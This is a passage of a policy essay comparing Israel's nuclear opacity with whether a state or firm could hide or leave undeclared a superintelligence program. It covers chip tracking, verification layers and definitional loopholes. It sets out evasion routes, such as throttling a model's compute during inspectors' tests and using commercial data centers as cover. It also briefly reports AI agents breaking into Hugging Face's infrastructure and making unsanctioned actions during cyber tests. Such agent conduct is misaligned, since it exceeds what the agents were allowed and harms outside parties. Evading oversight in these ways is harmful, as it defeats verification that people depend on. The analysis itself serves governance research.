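On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran, with the stated aim of preventing it from getting a nuclear weapon. Iranian missiles hit the Israeli towns of Dimona and Arad in March. The strikes caused no radioactive release, but The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that they exposed gaps in Israel's air defenses. It also quoted an American official as saying the possibility of an Israeli nuclear response to very heavy civilian deaths came up "frequently". The US government would not discuss Israel's nuclear weapons even while its forces were fighting alongside Israel's.

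Joaquin Castro, a Texas Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs and Intelligence committees, asked about Israel's capabilities at a hearing on 25 March. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's under secretary for arms control, said he could not answer. On 4 May, Castro and 29 other House Democrats wrote to Secretary of State Marco Rubio. AFP's *US progressive Democrats demand end to silence on Israel nuclear policy* (2026) described the letter as breaking decades of reticence in both parties. *Democratic Lawmakers Challenge U.S. Policy on Israeli Nuclear Weapons* (Rostampour, 2026) reported that the signers included both leaders of the congressional working group on nuclear arms control.

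*Time to Stop Pretending Israel Does Not Have Nuclear Weapons*, a newsletter by the longtime arms-control analyst Cirincione, contains the full text. The members asked Rubio 11 questions and gave him two weeks to answer. They asked what weapons Israel had, what Dimona produced, and what risk further strikes there would pose to Americans in the region. They also asked whether Israel had told Washington when it would use nuclear weapons, or given any assurance that it would not. The last three questions were about the silence: what stopped DiNanno from answering, what the department told its staff, and who had issued the rules.

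The members made two demands in their letter. They wanted Congress to know the facts, since it shares responsibility for the war. A secret briefing could meet that demand without ending the policy of opacity. They also wanted officials to be free to speak in public. They argued that the United States openly acknowledges the arsenals of Russia, China, India, Pakistan and North Korea, and cannot run a coherent policy towards Iran and Saudi Arabia while refusing to discuss Israel's arsenal. They offered to change the law if disclosure would trigger sanctions, as Congress had once done for India.

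The State Department referred the members to the Israeli government. At a hearing on 3 June, Castro called this "a very bizarre response" and asked Rubio whether Israel had nuclear weapons. DeCamp's *Rubio* (2026), an article for Antiwar.com, gives the fullest version of the reply. Rubio said that most of the world believed it did, but that Israel had never acknowledged it and that, "as a feature of our foreign policy", Washington did not discuss it that way either. Castro said he was shocked that the government would not find out what Israel's red lines were. Rubio called the concern fair and, as the Dominican Republic Post reported, offered a fuller answer in a classified setting.

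Rubio described the policy of silence in public, which officials rarely do, but he still followed it. By offering a classified answer, he met the members' first demand and avoided the second. No Arab government is known to have changed its nuclear plans in response. That is weak evidence of how Arab governments would respond to a formal announcement, since Rubio was careful not to make one.

Benjamin Netanyahu seemed relaxed enough to joke about Israel's nuclear program. CNN's *60 years of denial about Israel's nuclear weapons program* (2026) reports that in a speech on 14 July he mentioned a "textile factory" meeting with the head of the Atomic Energy Commission, an allusion to the 1960 cover story.

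Castro told CNN in November that the American policy had become "reckless and dangerous", because the United States was fighting alongside Israel without knowing its red lines. An opinion article in The Washington Post (2024) had also objected that the policy kept American and Israeli officials from working through nuclear war scenarios together. This may be the best argument against the silence as it now operates. In 1969 the United States was trying to keep a distant arsenal out of a superpower rivalry, but in 2026 its own soldiers could be hit if the war escalated.

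Matthew Kroenig, a nuclear strategist at Georgetown University, warned on CNN that an Israeli announcement might increase the pressure on other countries in the region to follow, and that a "runaway nuclear arms race" there would be bad for the United States. Saudi Arabia is the country people usually have in mind. It has negotiated a nuclear cooperation agreement with Washington, which is now before Congress, and the House members say it has kept the ability to enrich uranium. But Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman said in 2023 that his country would have to get a bomb if Iran got one. Saudi leaders have lived beside Israel's arsenal for decades and seem to have adjusted to it. Kroenig's warning would be more convincing if an announcement came with threats or a test.

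A reader of Cirincione's newsletter pointed out a better reason for caution. When an Israeli politician talks about using nuclear weapons, as a minister did over Gaza in 2023, the government can disown the remark because official policy forbids such talk. If Israel acknowledged its arsenal, far-right ministers might make these threats more freely. Castro worries about the same ministers but draws the opposite conclusion. In an interview with the Israeli newspaper Haaretz, which Yakın Doğu Haber's *ABD'de bir ilk* ("A first in the US") summarized on 23 November, he said that their place in the government made it more urgent to know what weapons Israel had and when it would use them.

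Castro also said he would use the tools of the majority in the next Congress to get a clear answer. Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 House seats in November, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Midterm Elections Augur Oversight Shift* (2026), and will control both chambers from January 2027. Committee chairs can call hearings and issue subpoenas, and Congress could require the administration to report on Israel's weapons every year. That would create a recurring deadline like the one that eventually led the United States to cut off aid to Pakistan.

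Castro's party may well not follow him. His 30 signers amount to fewer than one in eight of the Democrats in the new House, and Gregory Meeks, who did not sign, will chair the Foreign Affairs Committee. Solender (2026) reports in *House Democrats' pro-Israel wing gains power on panel overseeing foreign policy* that the party's pro-Israel wing has also gained influence on the committee. President Trump could veto a reporting requirement, and 259 votes fall short of the two-thirds needed to override him. When CNN asked the State Department about Israel's arsenal in November, a spokesman replied that it "does not comment publicly on reports regarding specific platforms and postures".

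Trump himself may have unintentionally weakened the arrangement. On 3 November he said the United States might stop its military aid to Israel, worth nearly $4 billion a year, at the end of the year because the Israelis "no longer need it". Much of the risk to Israel in admitting to its weapons is that it could lose American support. If the aid stops anyway, an Israeli government that wanted to announce its arsenal would have less to lose.

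## Could a superintelligence program be hidden?

Israel hid the Dimona reactor for less than three years, and other governments had begun to guess the site's purpose long before Israel's silence became settled policy. A state or firm pursuing superintelligence despite a norm against it would also have something to hide from the start, when its rivals could most easily stop it. Whether they found out in time would depend on what the program needed. Chips, electricity and buildings are hard to hide in large amounts. Researchers are easier to hide but may talk, and ideas leave almost no trace.

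The odds also depend on who is hiding the program. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher 2026) considers three kinds of violator: a skilled government with secret data centers, an established AI company, and academics or others with few resources. A company is the easiest to watch, since everyone knows where it is and its own government can search it. Academics would probably make slow progress. A government hiding a project on its own territory is the hard case, because it controls the police and the borders.

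### Chips

AI chips have a narrower supply chain than anything else such a program needs. TSMC of Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced ones, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). A single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the chips' finest circuits. Consumer hardware is a poor substitute. In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the blogger Scott Alexander writes that an H100 AI chip costs about $40,000 and that hundreds of smaller chips cannot efficiently replace one, because of delays and memory limits.

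*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) therefore recommends tracking chips instead of searching for secret data centers. Governments would locate each chip once, at the factory or in a first count, and track it from then on. Inspectors could start immediately by visiting data centers, counting chips and installing cameras. Later, chips could report their own location. Each would hold a secret key and use it to sign replies to servers around the world. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply that arrives within two milliseconds of a server's request shows that the chip is less than 300 kilometres away. This works only if nobody can extract the key, so chips would first need better protection against tampering.

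Governments have already lost track of some AI chips. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but smugglers have supplied them anyway. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100 equivalents smuggled to China through 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, used two methods to estimate how many AI chips had been smuggled into China. Its researchers first added up the public allegations of diverted or missing chips, from indictments and news reports, and got almost 300,000 H100e. They adjusted this upward for undetected smuggling and downward for allegations that might be false or chips that might never have arrived, which gave a median of about 530,000. They also multiplied the likely number of Chinese dealers in banned chips by the likely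 sales of each, and got about 700,000. The final estimate combines the two results, with more weight on the first.

The weakest input is the share of smuggling that comes to light. Epoch AI assumes about a quarter, but gives a range of 10% to 80% in the main text and 10% to 60% in a note. The true total is close to what prosecutors and journalists have already alleged if most smuggling comes to light, but several times larger if only a tenth does.

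The median estimate is that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's AI computing power and 3% of the world's, which implies a world stock of around 22 million H100 equivalents. They provided about as much computing power as xAI, a leading American developer, had at the time. So smugglers got enough chips for a very large program past an export ban in about two years.

This is weaker evidence about what would happen under an international agreement. The chips went to many buyers, and one dealer told The New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time, so a government would still have had to gather them into one program. Reporters could find and question dealers because reselling banned chips is legal in China. A secret state program would be more discreet. But the United States has had no general right to count chips after their sale, which inspectors would have under the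 MIRI draft.

A state that makes its own chips has less need to smuggle them. David Feith, in an analysis published by the Hudson Institute, cites an estimate that the Chinese company Huawei will produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300 chips in 2026, only 1% to 2% of American output. A B300 equals roughly 2.5 H100e, so this would be 155,000 to 400,000 H100e. At that rate, China could accumulate 500,000 H100e in one to three years if it diverted all of these chips from companies that badly want them. Inspectors who monitored only TSMC would miss these chips, so an agreement would also need to give them access to Chinese factories.

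### Power and buildings

An H100 is rated at 700 watts, and its share of the server and network equipment brings the total to about 1.3 kilowatts. A hundred thousand of them therefore draw about 130 megawatts (MW) before cooling, roughly as much as 100,000 American homes.

The power draw of a hidden program with 500,000 H100e would depend on the age of its chips, because newer chips do more computing per watt. A B200, the Nvidia chip that smugglers' customers most wanted in 2025, counts as about 2.5 H100e and draws about 1.8 kilowatts, including its share of the server's power. The last row of the table is for a hypothetical later chip that does twice as much computing per watt.

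| Chips | Number needed | Power before cooling |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 500,000 | 650 MW |
| B200 | 200,000 | 360 MW |
| A later chip, twice as efficient as the B200 | Depends on the chip | 180 MW |

Even a 180 MW data center needs a substation and high-voltage lines, and it releases nearly all of that power as heat, which satellites can detect along with the equipment. 404 Media's *Researchers are hunting America for hidden datacenters* (2026) describes how Epoch AI uses satellite images, building permits and other local records to map American data centers, including their power and owners. If a small nonprofit can do this, an intelligence agency with better satellites should be able to find most large sites abroad, although a secret site would have no public permits to confirm what the images showed.

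A building's purpose is harder to determine. Many industrial sites use a lot of electricity and give off heat, and a forbidden training run looks the same from above as a permitted one. Israel benefited from the same ambiguity at Dimona, where American diplomats saw the construction before they knew its purpose. As ordinary data centers multiply, a new one attracts less attention. Scher and Thiergart add that developers are learning to train a single model across several sites, so a large program need not be in one conspicuous location. This is another of their reasons for tracking the chips.

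A program of this size would have far more computing power than the MIRI draft allows. An H100 can do about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second at the precision commonly used for training, and developers typically get about 40% of that in practice. Half a million H100s would do 2 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second and reach the draft's ceiling of 10<sup>24</sup> operations in under an hour and a half. In a hundred days they could complete a training run more than 400 times as large as the one behind DeepSeek-R1.

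The draft's other threshold is sixteen H100s, the most anyone could keep outside monitored facilities. They draw about 20 kilowatts, as much as two or three home chargers for electric cars, so no satellite would detect them. But they would need about five years to reach 10<sup>24</sup> operations. The limit makes sense for training runs, since a cluster too small to detect would also be too slow to matter, but it works less well for research.

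### Researchers and ideas

A better algorithm can replace many chips, and developing one may take very few. Scher reports a 2025 study in which Barnett estimated the computing power used to develop each of the algorithmic innovations behind two large models, Meta's Llama 3 and China's DeepSeek-V3. About half of the innovations had needed less than the equivalent of eight H100 chips, or around 10<sup>21</sup> operations in total. Eight H100s could do that in about four days. Scher calls clusters of this size "effectively undetectable" because no known method could reliably find them all.

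They would also fall below both of the MIRI draft's computing thresholds. The draft's separate restriction on research would cover them, but checking for new ideas is much harder than counting chips, because an idea may exist only in a notebook or in someone's head.

Engineers at leading companies report that many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large models. Scher also cites Gundlach and colleagues, who found that some of the most important innovations give different benefits at small and large scale. A secret group could therefore collect promising ideas without being noticed, but would need a large cluster to learn which ones worked. Barnett's figure describes how much of the research could escape detection, and does not mean that anyone could build superintelligence with eight chips.

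Researchers are easier to count than ideas. Estimates of how many people matter to frontier AI research range from thousands, counting only technical staff at leading companies, to tens of millions, counting every software engineer. Scher thinks tens of thousands is reasonable. An intelligence agency could keep track of that many, and might notice if several hundred stopped publishing or moved to the same town. Making the research a crime would discourage most of them. Scher guesses that total effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. It would apply least to researchers whose own government had ordered the work.

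### Six layers of verification

According to Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, inspectors must check both that a country's declared computing is what the country says it is and that the country does no undeclared large-scale computing. Undeclared work could take place at a secret site or in spare time at a known one.

Inspectors can check known sites for misuse through compute accounting. Suppose a data center runs 100,000 H100s for 30 days. The owner lists every job, and the inspectors repeat a sample of them on computers that both sides trust to confirm that the list is accurate. The owner could have used only the remaining time for something else. At the speeds assumed above, those chips do about 10<sup>26</sup> operations in a month, a hundred times the MIRI draft's ceiling, so the inspectors would have to account for about 99% of the time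 to rule out a forbidden run.

Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent sources of evidence, which they call layers:

- Security features inside the chips keep a record of what each chip does.
- Network taps copy the data that passes between chips, so that inspectors can compare it with the declared work.
- Sensors such as power meters show how much computing a site really did.
- Whistleblower programs protect and reward staff who report violations.
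- Interviews with staff may turn up inconsistencies.
- Intelligence agencies use spies, hacking and intercepted communications.

In principle, each of the six layers could verify an agreement on its own, and a violator would have to evade all of them. Whistleblower programs and interviews could begin with little preparation, but their success would depend on how many people knew the secret and how loyal they were. The technical layers are less ready, and violators could probably get around them until engineers solved a list of open problems. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a less robust supplement to the six layers, and they consider only projects that use thousands of chips for months.

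The taps and sensors would help mainly with known sites, since nobody can install them at a site that hasn't been found. Finding a secret site would depend on counting chips and on information from people. This fits the conclusion of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) that governments could verify rules on data centers within a few years with a serious effort, while some other AI activities would be harder to check.

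Scher lists 28 ways to verify restrictions on research, eight of them aimed at covert projects, and puts whistleblowers first among those eight. The model for rewarding them is a US Securities and Exchange Commission program that gives informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An informant from a closed country might care more about asylum for their whole family than about money. Scher also proposes international search warrants. The Chemical Weapons Convention already lets any member demand an inspection of any site in another member's territory at short notice, with no right of refusal, but no member has used this power. Inspection rights would not deter many violators if governments were reluctant to use them.

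Intelligence agencies would have to do much of the remaining work of detecting a hidden program. The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, recommends that American agencies develop ways to monitor AI computing abroad without the other side's cooperation, which suggests that it considers current methods inadequate. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, argues that AI will make technical spying cheap but will also flood the world with noise and disinformation, which would make human sources more important.

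### The Soviet biological weapons program

The Soviet biological weapons program, the largest known case of concealment inside an arms treaty, shows how long human sources can take to appear. The Soviet Union was one of three governments that sponsored the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and bans developing and stockpiling such weapons. At about the same time, the Soviet government was expanding its own program, partly through Biopreparat, an organization that looked like a civilian drug and vaccine enterprise. At its height the program employed tens of thousands of people.

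The Biological Weapons Convention provided for no inspections. American analysts could see suspicious buildings from space, but vaccine factories and biological weapons factories look much alike. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain and described the Soviet biological weapons program. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, reached the United States in 1992, and President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the program that same year.

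So the program survived for about 17 years after the treaty opened for signature, despite its size and a fatal accident. As a crude estimate, if 30,000 people worked in it for 15 years, one insider with detailed knowledge came forward per 450,000 person-years. At that rate, a superintelligence program of 2,000 people would have about a 4% chance of producing such an insider in ten years. If one person in 10,000 came forward each year, perhaps because of rewards and asylum, the chance would be about 86%.

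The Soviet rate is probably too low for most countries today. Soviet citizens could rarely travel, and many of the employees did not know what their work was for. AI researchers are more mobile, and employees at today's firms have spoken out about much less serious matters. Still, the calculation suggests that a large staff does not guarantee a leak when the government controls the borders.

The Soviet program also needed nothing as scarce as an advanced chip. Its fermenters and growth media had many ordinary uses and suppliers, so inspectors could not have counted them the way they could count H100s. In that respect a superintelligence program would be easier to catch. But it might finish its work in less than the 17 years the West took to learn of the Soviet biological weapons, which could sit in storage in the meantime.

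### What "Plan A" estimates

The most detailed public estimates of how much a state could hide come from *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, an American nonprofit. It describes year by year how the United States and China might agree in 2029 to slow AI development and check each other's compliance. The project calls the scenario a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, American leaders have unusual foresight, but other governments, including China's, can cheat whenever doing so would benefit them.

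*What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) summarizes the steps in the search for chips. Companies that have bought more than 10,000 H100e, worth about $100 million, declare them first. Within a year, inspectors account for every company with more than 0.001% of the world's computing power, or about 2,800 H100e. Sellers cannot trace about 1% of chips. Analysts use satellites to find the data centers that hold half of these, and the governments offer cash and legal amnesty to anyone who hands in the rest.

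People who cite the scenario often say that inspectors could locate 98.5% of all chips, a figure from *Introducing Plan A* (2026) by Scott Alexander, a contributor to the project. In the scenario's main text, each side becomes confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1%. The supplement on covert projects gives a range, and contributors to the project have also discussed a version with a smaller hidden program. The table converts all of these into chips, using the scenario's assumption of about 200 million H100e in the world at the start of 2029.

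| Where the figure comes from | Hidden share of world total | Hidden H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Alexander's essay | Up to 1.5% | Up to 3 million |
| Main text | Up to about 1% | Up to 2 million |
| Covert-project supplement, 80% interval | 0.1% to 1.4% | 200,000 to 2.8 million |
| Median in one version of the supplement | About 0.75% | 1.5 million |
| Version of events with a smaller hidden program | 0.25% | 500,000 |

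These figures mostly measure different things. The supplement estimates how much China could divert, starting a year before the deal, without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The median of 1.5 million does not allow for the chance that someone discovers the chips later. Alexander's 1.5% is close to the top of the supplement's range, so it is closer to a cautious upper limit than to the expected amount. The main text describes what each side is confident of by the end of the first year, after the searches and the amnesty.

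The program of 500,000 H100e in the power example would therefore be well within the range that the AI Futures Project thinks China could hide. At the end of 2025, it would have made up more than 2% of the world's AI chips. By 2029 in the scenario, the world total has grown so much that the program makes up a quarter of 1%, which is less than the inspectors' likely margin of error.

A smaller share also makes the hidden program less dangerous, and is the main reason the project expects it to be slow. About half of the 200 million H100e in the scenario are used for AI research and development, so the hidden program would have one two-hundredth of the computing power that everyone else uses for this work. According to Alexander, the project calculates that even a program with the full 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

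That estimate depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve. Suppose that at the start of the deal, building a dangerous system takes a hundred times more computing power than the hidden program has. If better algorithms halve the requirement every year, the program can build one in under seven years. If they halve it every two years, it takes about 13 years, and if they halve it every five, about 33. "More than a decade" is plausible only if the agreement slows research as well as limiting chips, and Barnett's finding shows how hard it is to enforce a slowdown in research.

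The hidden program would be sizable in absolute terms. It would have about three-quarters of the amount of computing power that Epoch AI compares to xAI's total at the end of 2025. A government could train very capable models with that, even if it stayed far behind the rest of the world.

### What the critics say about Plan A

Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the plan still requires trust, because each side would have to believe the other's first declaration of its chips and trust the monitoring devices and inspectors. He also notes that, by the project's own assessment, many of the necessary systems do not yet exist, and work on some of them has not started or is behind schedule. His point about the first declaration is the most serious for concealment, because even perfect monitoring of the declared chips would never reveal those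 a government had set aside before the count began.

Other critics worry that a hidden program could use published research. The scenario requires developers to publish nearly all AI research, so that no company or country can build up a secret lead. It acknowledges that a hidden program would benefit too, and therefore calls for progress during the deal to come from adding chips in monitored data centers, which a hidden program cannot copy, while regulators hold back new algorithms. Some readers doubt that regulators could do this. They expect someone to eventually find a method efficient enough to run on modest hardware, after which counting large data centers would not help much.

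A few critics think the scenario exaggerates the importance of hidden programs. They argue that spies would probably find one, and that a government with a secret, clever AI would still have to build factories, robots or weapons before it could dominate anyone, and satellites would see them. This argument makes military takeover by ordinary means less worrying, but it does little to address the fear that the builders would lose control of the system, which could happen before there was anything visible to detect.

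*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* raises the problem of what would count as discovering a hidden program. Radar stations can detect a missile launch, and each nuclear power knows that the others would see it. With AI, the warning might be a panel of experts disagreeing about missing chips and an unexplained power line. The same problem applies to the supplement's phrase "unambiguous evidence", since a government could be fairly sure for years that a rival had a hidden program before it could prove it to anyone else.

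### Automated research and cheaper training

AI systems already do part of the work of AI researchers, and Scher expects them to do much of it, perhaps all, by the time an agreement comes into force. A hidden program would then need fewer people. If one person in 10,000 came forward each year, the higher rate used for the Soviet comparison, a program of 2,000 people would have an 86% chance of exposure within ten years, while a program of 100 would have about a 10% chance. Whistleblowing and interviews could start sooner than the other layers of detection, but automation would weaken them first.

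Replacing researchers with AI systems also has a drawback for the hidden program, because the systems need chips. Running hundreds of thousands of automated researchers day and night would take computing power away from experiments and training. The more a program relies on them, the more its success depends on the hardware that inspectors are best able to count. Scher warns, however, that smaller models can run on consumer hardware, and anyone can copy them. Nobody yet knows how much a shortage of computing power would slow automated research, and existing studies reach different conclusions.

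The inspectors could also use AI to review code for signs of forbidden research, search satellite images, and compare millions of sales records with what companies declare. Close monitoring of AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than close monitoring of people. Plan A expresses hope that better lie detectors and monitoring that protects privacy will make each side very confident by 2040 that the other has no hidden program. That would take a real advance, since scientists have not established that today's polygraphs are reliable for screening. Baker and colleagues also warn that governments could abuse such tools.

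Cheaper training is the more lasting problem. With each improvement in chips or algorithms, inspectors must be able to find smaller amounts of hardware. Alexander expects that once someone can train a dangerous system on the kind of hardware a university owns, distrustful governments could not verify any agreement, because anyone might have a few such machines. He thinks governments could delay this for a while with little sacrifice, but that stopping it might require authoritarian measures or slower economic growth. The computing limits in the MIRI draft would probably have to fall as methods improved.

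Whether a program could be hidden therefore depends heavily on when governments begin counting chips. A program large enough to succeed would be unlikely to stay hidden for long if counting began while training still required huge data centers and thousands of specialists. If counting began after AI systems had taken over most of the research, a government could already have capable automated researchers stored on its own computers, and counting chips would not reveal them.

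## Could a program that others know about stay undeclared?

Inspectors who found a very large data center would still have to establish what its owner was using it for. The owner could say it was running a cloud business or a national science laboratory, and decline to discuss anything else. Other governments might be fairly sure that the owner was trying to build superintelligence, much as they are sure about Israel's arsenal. How long such a program could stay undeclared depends mainly on what the norm forbids and on whether any event could settle what the data center was being used for.

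### What would count as "introducing" superintelligence

In 1968, Yitzhak Rabin and Paul Warnke argued about what it meant to introduce nuclear weapons, but they agreed on what a nuclear weapon was. Superintelligence has no such agreed definition. "AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks" doesn't specify how far, at how many tasks or compared with whom. If a system outdid every living mathematician but ran a business badly, its owner could deny, without lying, that it was superintelligent.

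The US government has recently made the word "superintelligence" vaguer. On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in their documents. According to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026), the order gives the new term the meaning that US law already gives to AI, and gives the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a proper definition for Congress. The term was still causing confusion in December, according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026), and leading developers did not all define it the same way either. Under the order's definition, a spam filter probably counts as super intelligence. An American official could therefore announce that the country had super intelligence without admitting to anything a ban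 would forbid.

Negotiators would have to replace the word with something outsiders could check. The table lists four candidates and what an owner could keep secret under each.

| Where the rule draws the line | What outsiders might see | What the owner could decline to admit |
|---|---|---|
| Computation used in training | Chips, buildings and power use | That the chips did a training run, or that several runs were stages of one |
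| Measured capability | Scores on tests the owner agreed to | That the system does much better with more computing time |
| Automated AI research | Faster progress with fewer researchers | How much of the work AI does without people |
| Release | The product | That a stronger system exists inside the organization |

### Training computation and measured capability

One advantage of a limit on training computation, like the 10<sup>24</sup> operations in the MIRI draft, is that outsiders can use the number of chips to estimate the most computation an owner could have used. But they cannot tell how the owner divided the chips' time. A company might train a model with 9 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, save it, and later continue training the saved copy with as many again. The company would stay within the limit unless the rule adds the two runs together.

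Modern training methods make it even harder to distinguish training a model from using one. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, and training strengthens whatever led to the successful attempts. Much of the chips' time goes into producing the attempts, which is the same kind of work as answering customers. Companies also use existing models to write training data for new ones. An owner could describe both activities as ordinary use of a finished model.

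No one would know how much computation is dangerous. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, lists the scale of computing needed to reach key thresholds among the open technical questions that matter most to governments. An owner caught exceeding a limit on computation could therefore argue that it had broken a technical rule but built nothing remarkable.

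Testing the model directly would come closer to measuring what people fear, but the result depends on the test conditions. Pruet and colleagues point out that models can now spend more computing time reasoning before they answer, and that with enough of it they can do many tasks they can't do with little. An owner that wanted a low score could therefore limit the model's computing time during the inspectors' tests.

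Even willing owners and skilled testers have trouble measuring the strongest models. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities, ran Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper bound on what the model could do. METR thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but it based that judgment partly on information from Anthropic. It had already had trouble measuring an earlier version, Claude Mythos Preview. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* gives METR's estimate that the earlier model could complete, half the time, tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours, with a confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. If a treaty had set its limit at 24 hours, both the owner and its accusers could have cited that estimate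 to support their case.

Unlike a government that has built a bomb, the owner of an AI model may be unsure what it has. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model in August 2026 because it could not rule out that Astra had reached the company's own "critical" level of cyberattack capability. About two weeks later, Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that the company said Astra had reached that level. An owner less eager to find out could have put off the tests and truthfully said it knew of no such capability.

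### Automated research and release

Many researchers expect superintelligence to come from AI systems that do most of the work of improving AI, so a rule might forbid automating that work beyond some point. But it is hard to determine what share of research a machine has done. According to a list of criticisms that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic's Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI development tasks. That percentage depends on what counts as a task and as leading one, and the company is best placed to choose both definitions.

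Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for automated research, which Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists as recently updated. The report rated the risk from automated research as low. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an outside commentary, observed that it did so with less conviction than before, because the models now scored too well on the company's best task-based tests for those tests to be informative. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. METR could reach only that tentative conclusion after seeing a private version of the report and much other internal data, so a foreign intelligence service would struggle to reach a firmer one.

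Release is by far the easiest line to check and the closest to Rabin's 1968 definition, because the owner alone decides whether to cross it. A government or company could use superintelligence for weapons research, hacking or planning without ever releasing it. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) reported that Helen Toner, who heads a technology policy center at Georgetown University and used to sit on OpenAI's board, has suggested moving away from public release as the main safety checkpoint. Governments that wanted to avoid a confrontation might prefer to keep release as the main checkpoint, because they would not have to act as long as nobody released anything. Kissinger accepted Rabin's wording for the same reason.

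Of the four, limits on computation are the hardest for an uncooperative owner to evade, because they apply to hardware that other people can count. But they would work only if outsiders also had some right to see what the hardware was doing.

### Data centers as a cover story

Israel's claim that Dimona was a research reactor was partly true, but it concealed the weapons program only while Israel could hide the plant that separated plutonium.

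An AI data center has no obvious counterpart to the separation plant, because the same chips can serve real customers and train a forbidden model. If a commercial site had 500,000 H100-equivalents and its customers used 95% of them, the spare 25,000 would reach the MIRI draft's ceiling of 10<sup>24</sup> operations in about 28 hours at the speeds assumed in the earlier examples. In four months they could complete a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, about 25 times as large as the one behind DeepSeek-R1. The owner could invite journalists, publish its accounts and introduce its customers without saying anything false.

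The software provides similar cover. Pruet and colleagues write that the boundary between specialized and general AI is blurring as general systems take over specialized jobs. A ministry that announced a program to design drugs or forecast floods could reasonably train a broad model for it, hire the best researchers and buy the most advanced chips. Governments with early nuclear programs had fewer respectable reasons to buy what they needed.

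The cover story explains what the site is for but may not explain its size. If a country's declared uses need 100,000 chips and it has ten times as many, other governments will ask about the rest. Scher also suggests testing an organization's models for gains in ability that its permitted work cannot explain. Such tests could expose an organization that used forbidden methods in a product, but not one that kept its better model secret.

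### The missing test

A nuclear test happens at a particular moment, other countries record it, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty and American sanctions law both refer to such tests. Superintelligence would more likely arrive through a series of models, each somewhat better than the last. A government that had not reacted to the previous model would have no special reason to react to the next, and people might agree only years later, if ever, on which model was the first to count as superintelligent.

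The nearest thing to a test so far came in November 2026, when a mathematician at Anthropic presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers that people had long tried and failed to prove. The proof was found with an unreleased research version of Claude. A computer can check it, so nobody can dismiss it the way they could dismiss a satellite reading as a sensor fault. But it shows only what the system can do at mathematics, so the owner can still deny that the system is superintelligent by pointing to everything it does badly. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, mentions the proof and also writes that the companies' internal models have not yet surpassed human intellect in virtually every field.

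The owner also decides which results to publish. A government with an undeclared program could use its system's discoveries without announcing them, or credit them to its own scientists. India had to find a new name for a nuclear test that seismographs had recorded, and called it a "peaceful nuclear explosion." A theorem or a new alloy would not need relabeling, because scientists have always produced both.

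Accidents are harder for an owner to control. During internal testing in 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). The article also says the UK's AI Security Institute documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during its own cyber tests. An outside victim has no duty to keep the owner's secret. But a state could blame criminals for a break-in, or admit to the kind of ordinary hacking that most large powers already do. Like the Vela flash of 1979, such an accident would probably leave enough doubt to excuse a government that preferred not to respond.

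If superintelligence does not produce a dated event, an agreement could create one. Scher proposes that organizations capable of forbidden research submit periodic statements, signed by perhaps five or more employees from different divisions, that no such research is active or planned. An owner could not safely stay silent, because a missing statement would itself violate the agreement. The Pressler amendment put American presidents in a similar position over Pakistan. The rule would bind only states and firms under the agreement, and employees in a dictatorship might sign false statements. For companies in open countries, it seems more promising than waiting for a test.

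### What companies say about their unreleased models

More than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI told Mills that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than the ones they sell. This shows how much a known organization can withhold. It is not opacity, however, because the companies freely acknowledge that stronger models exist, and no norm yet gives them a reason to avoid saying so.

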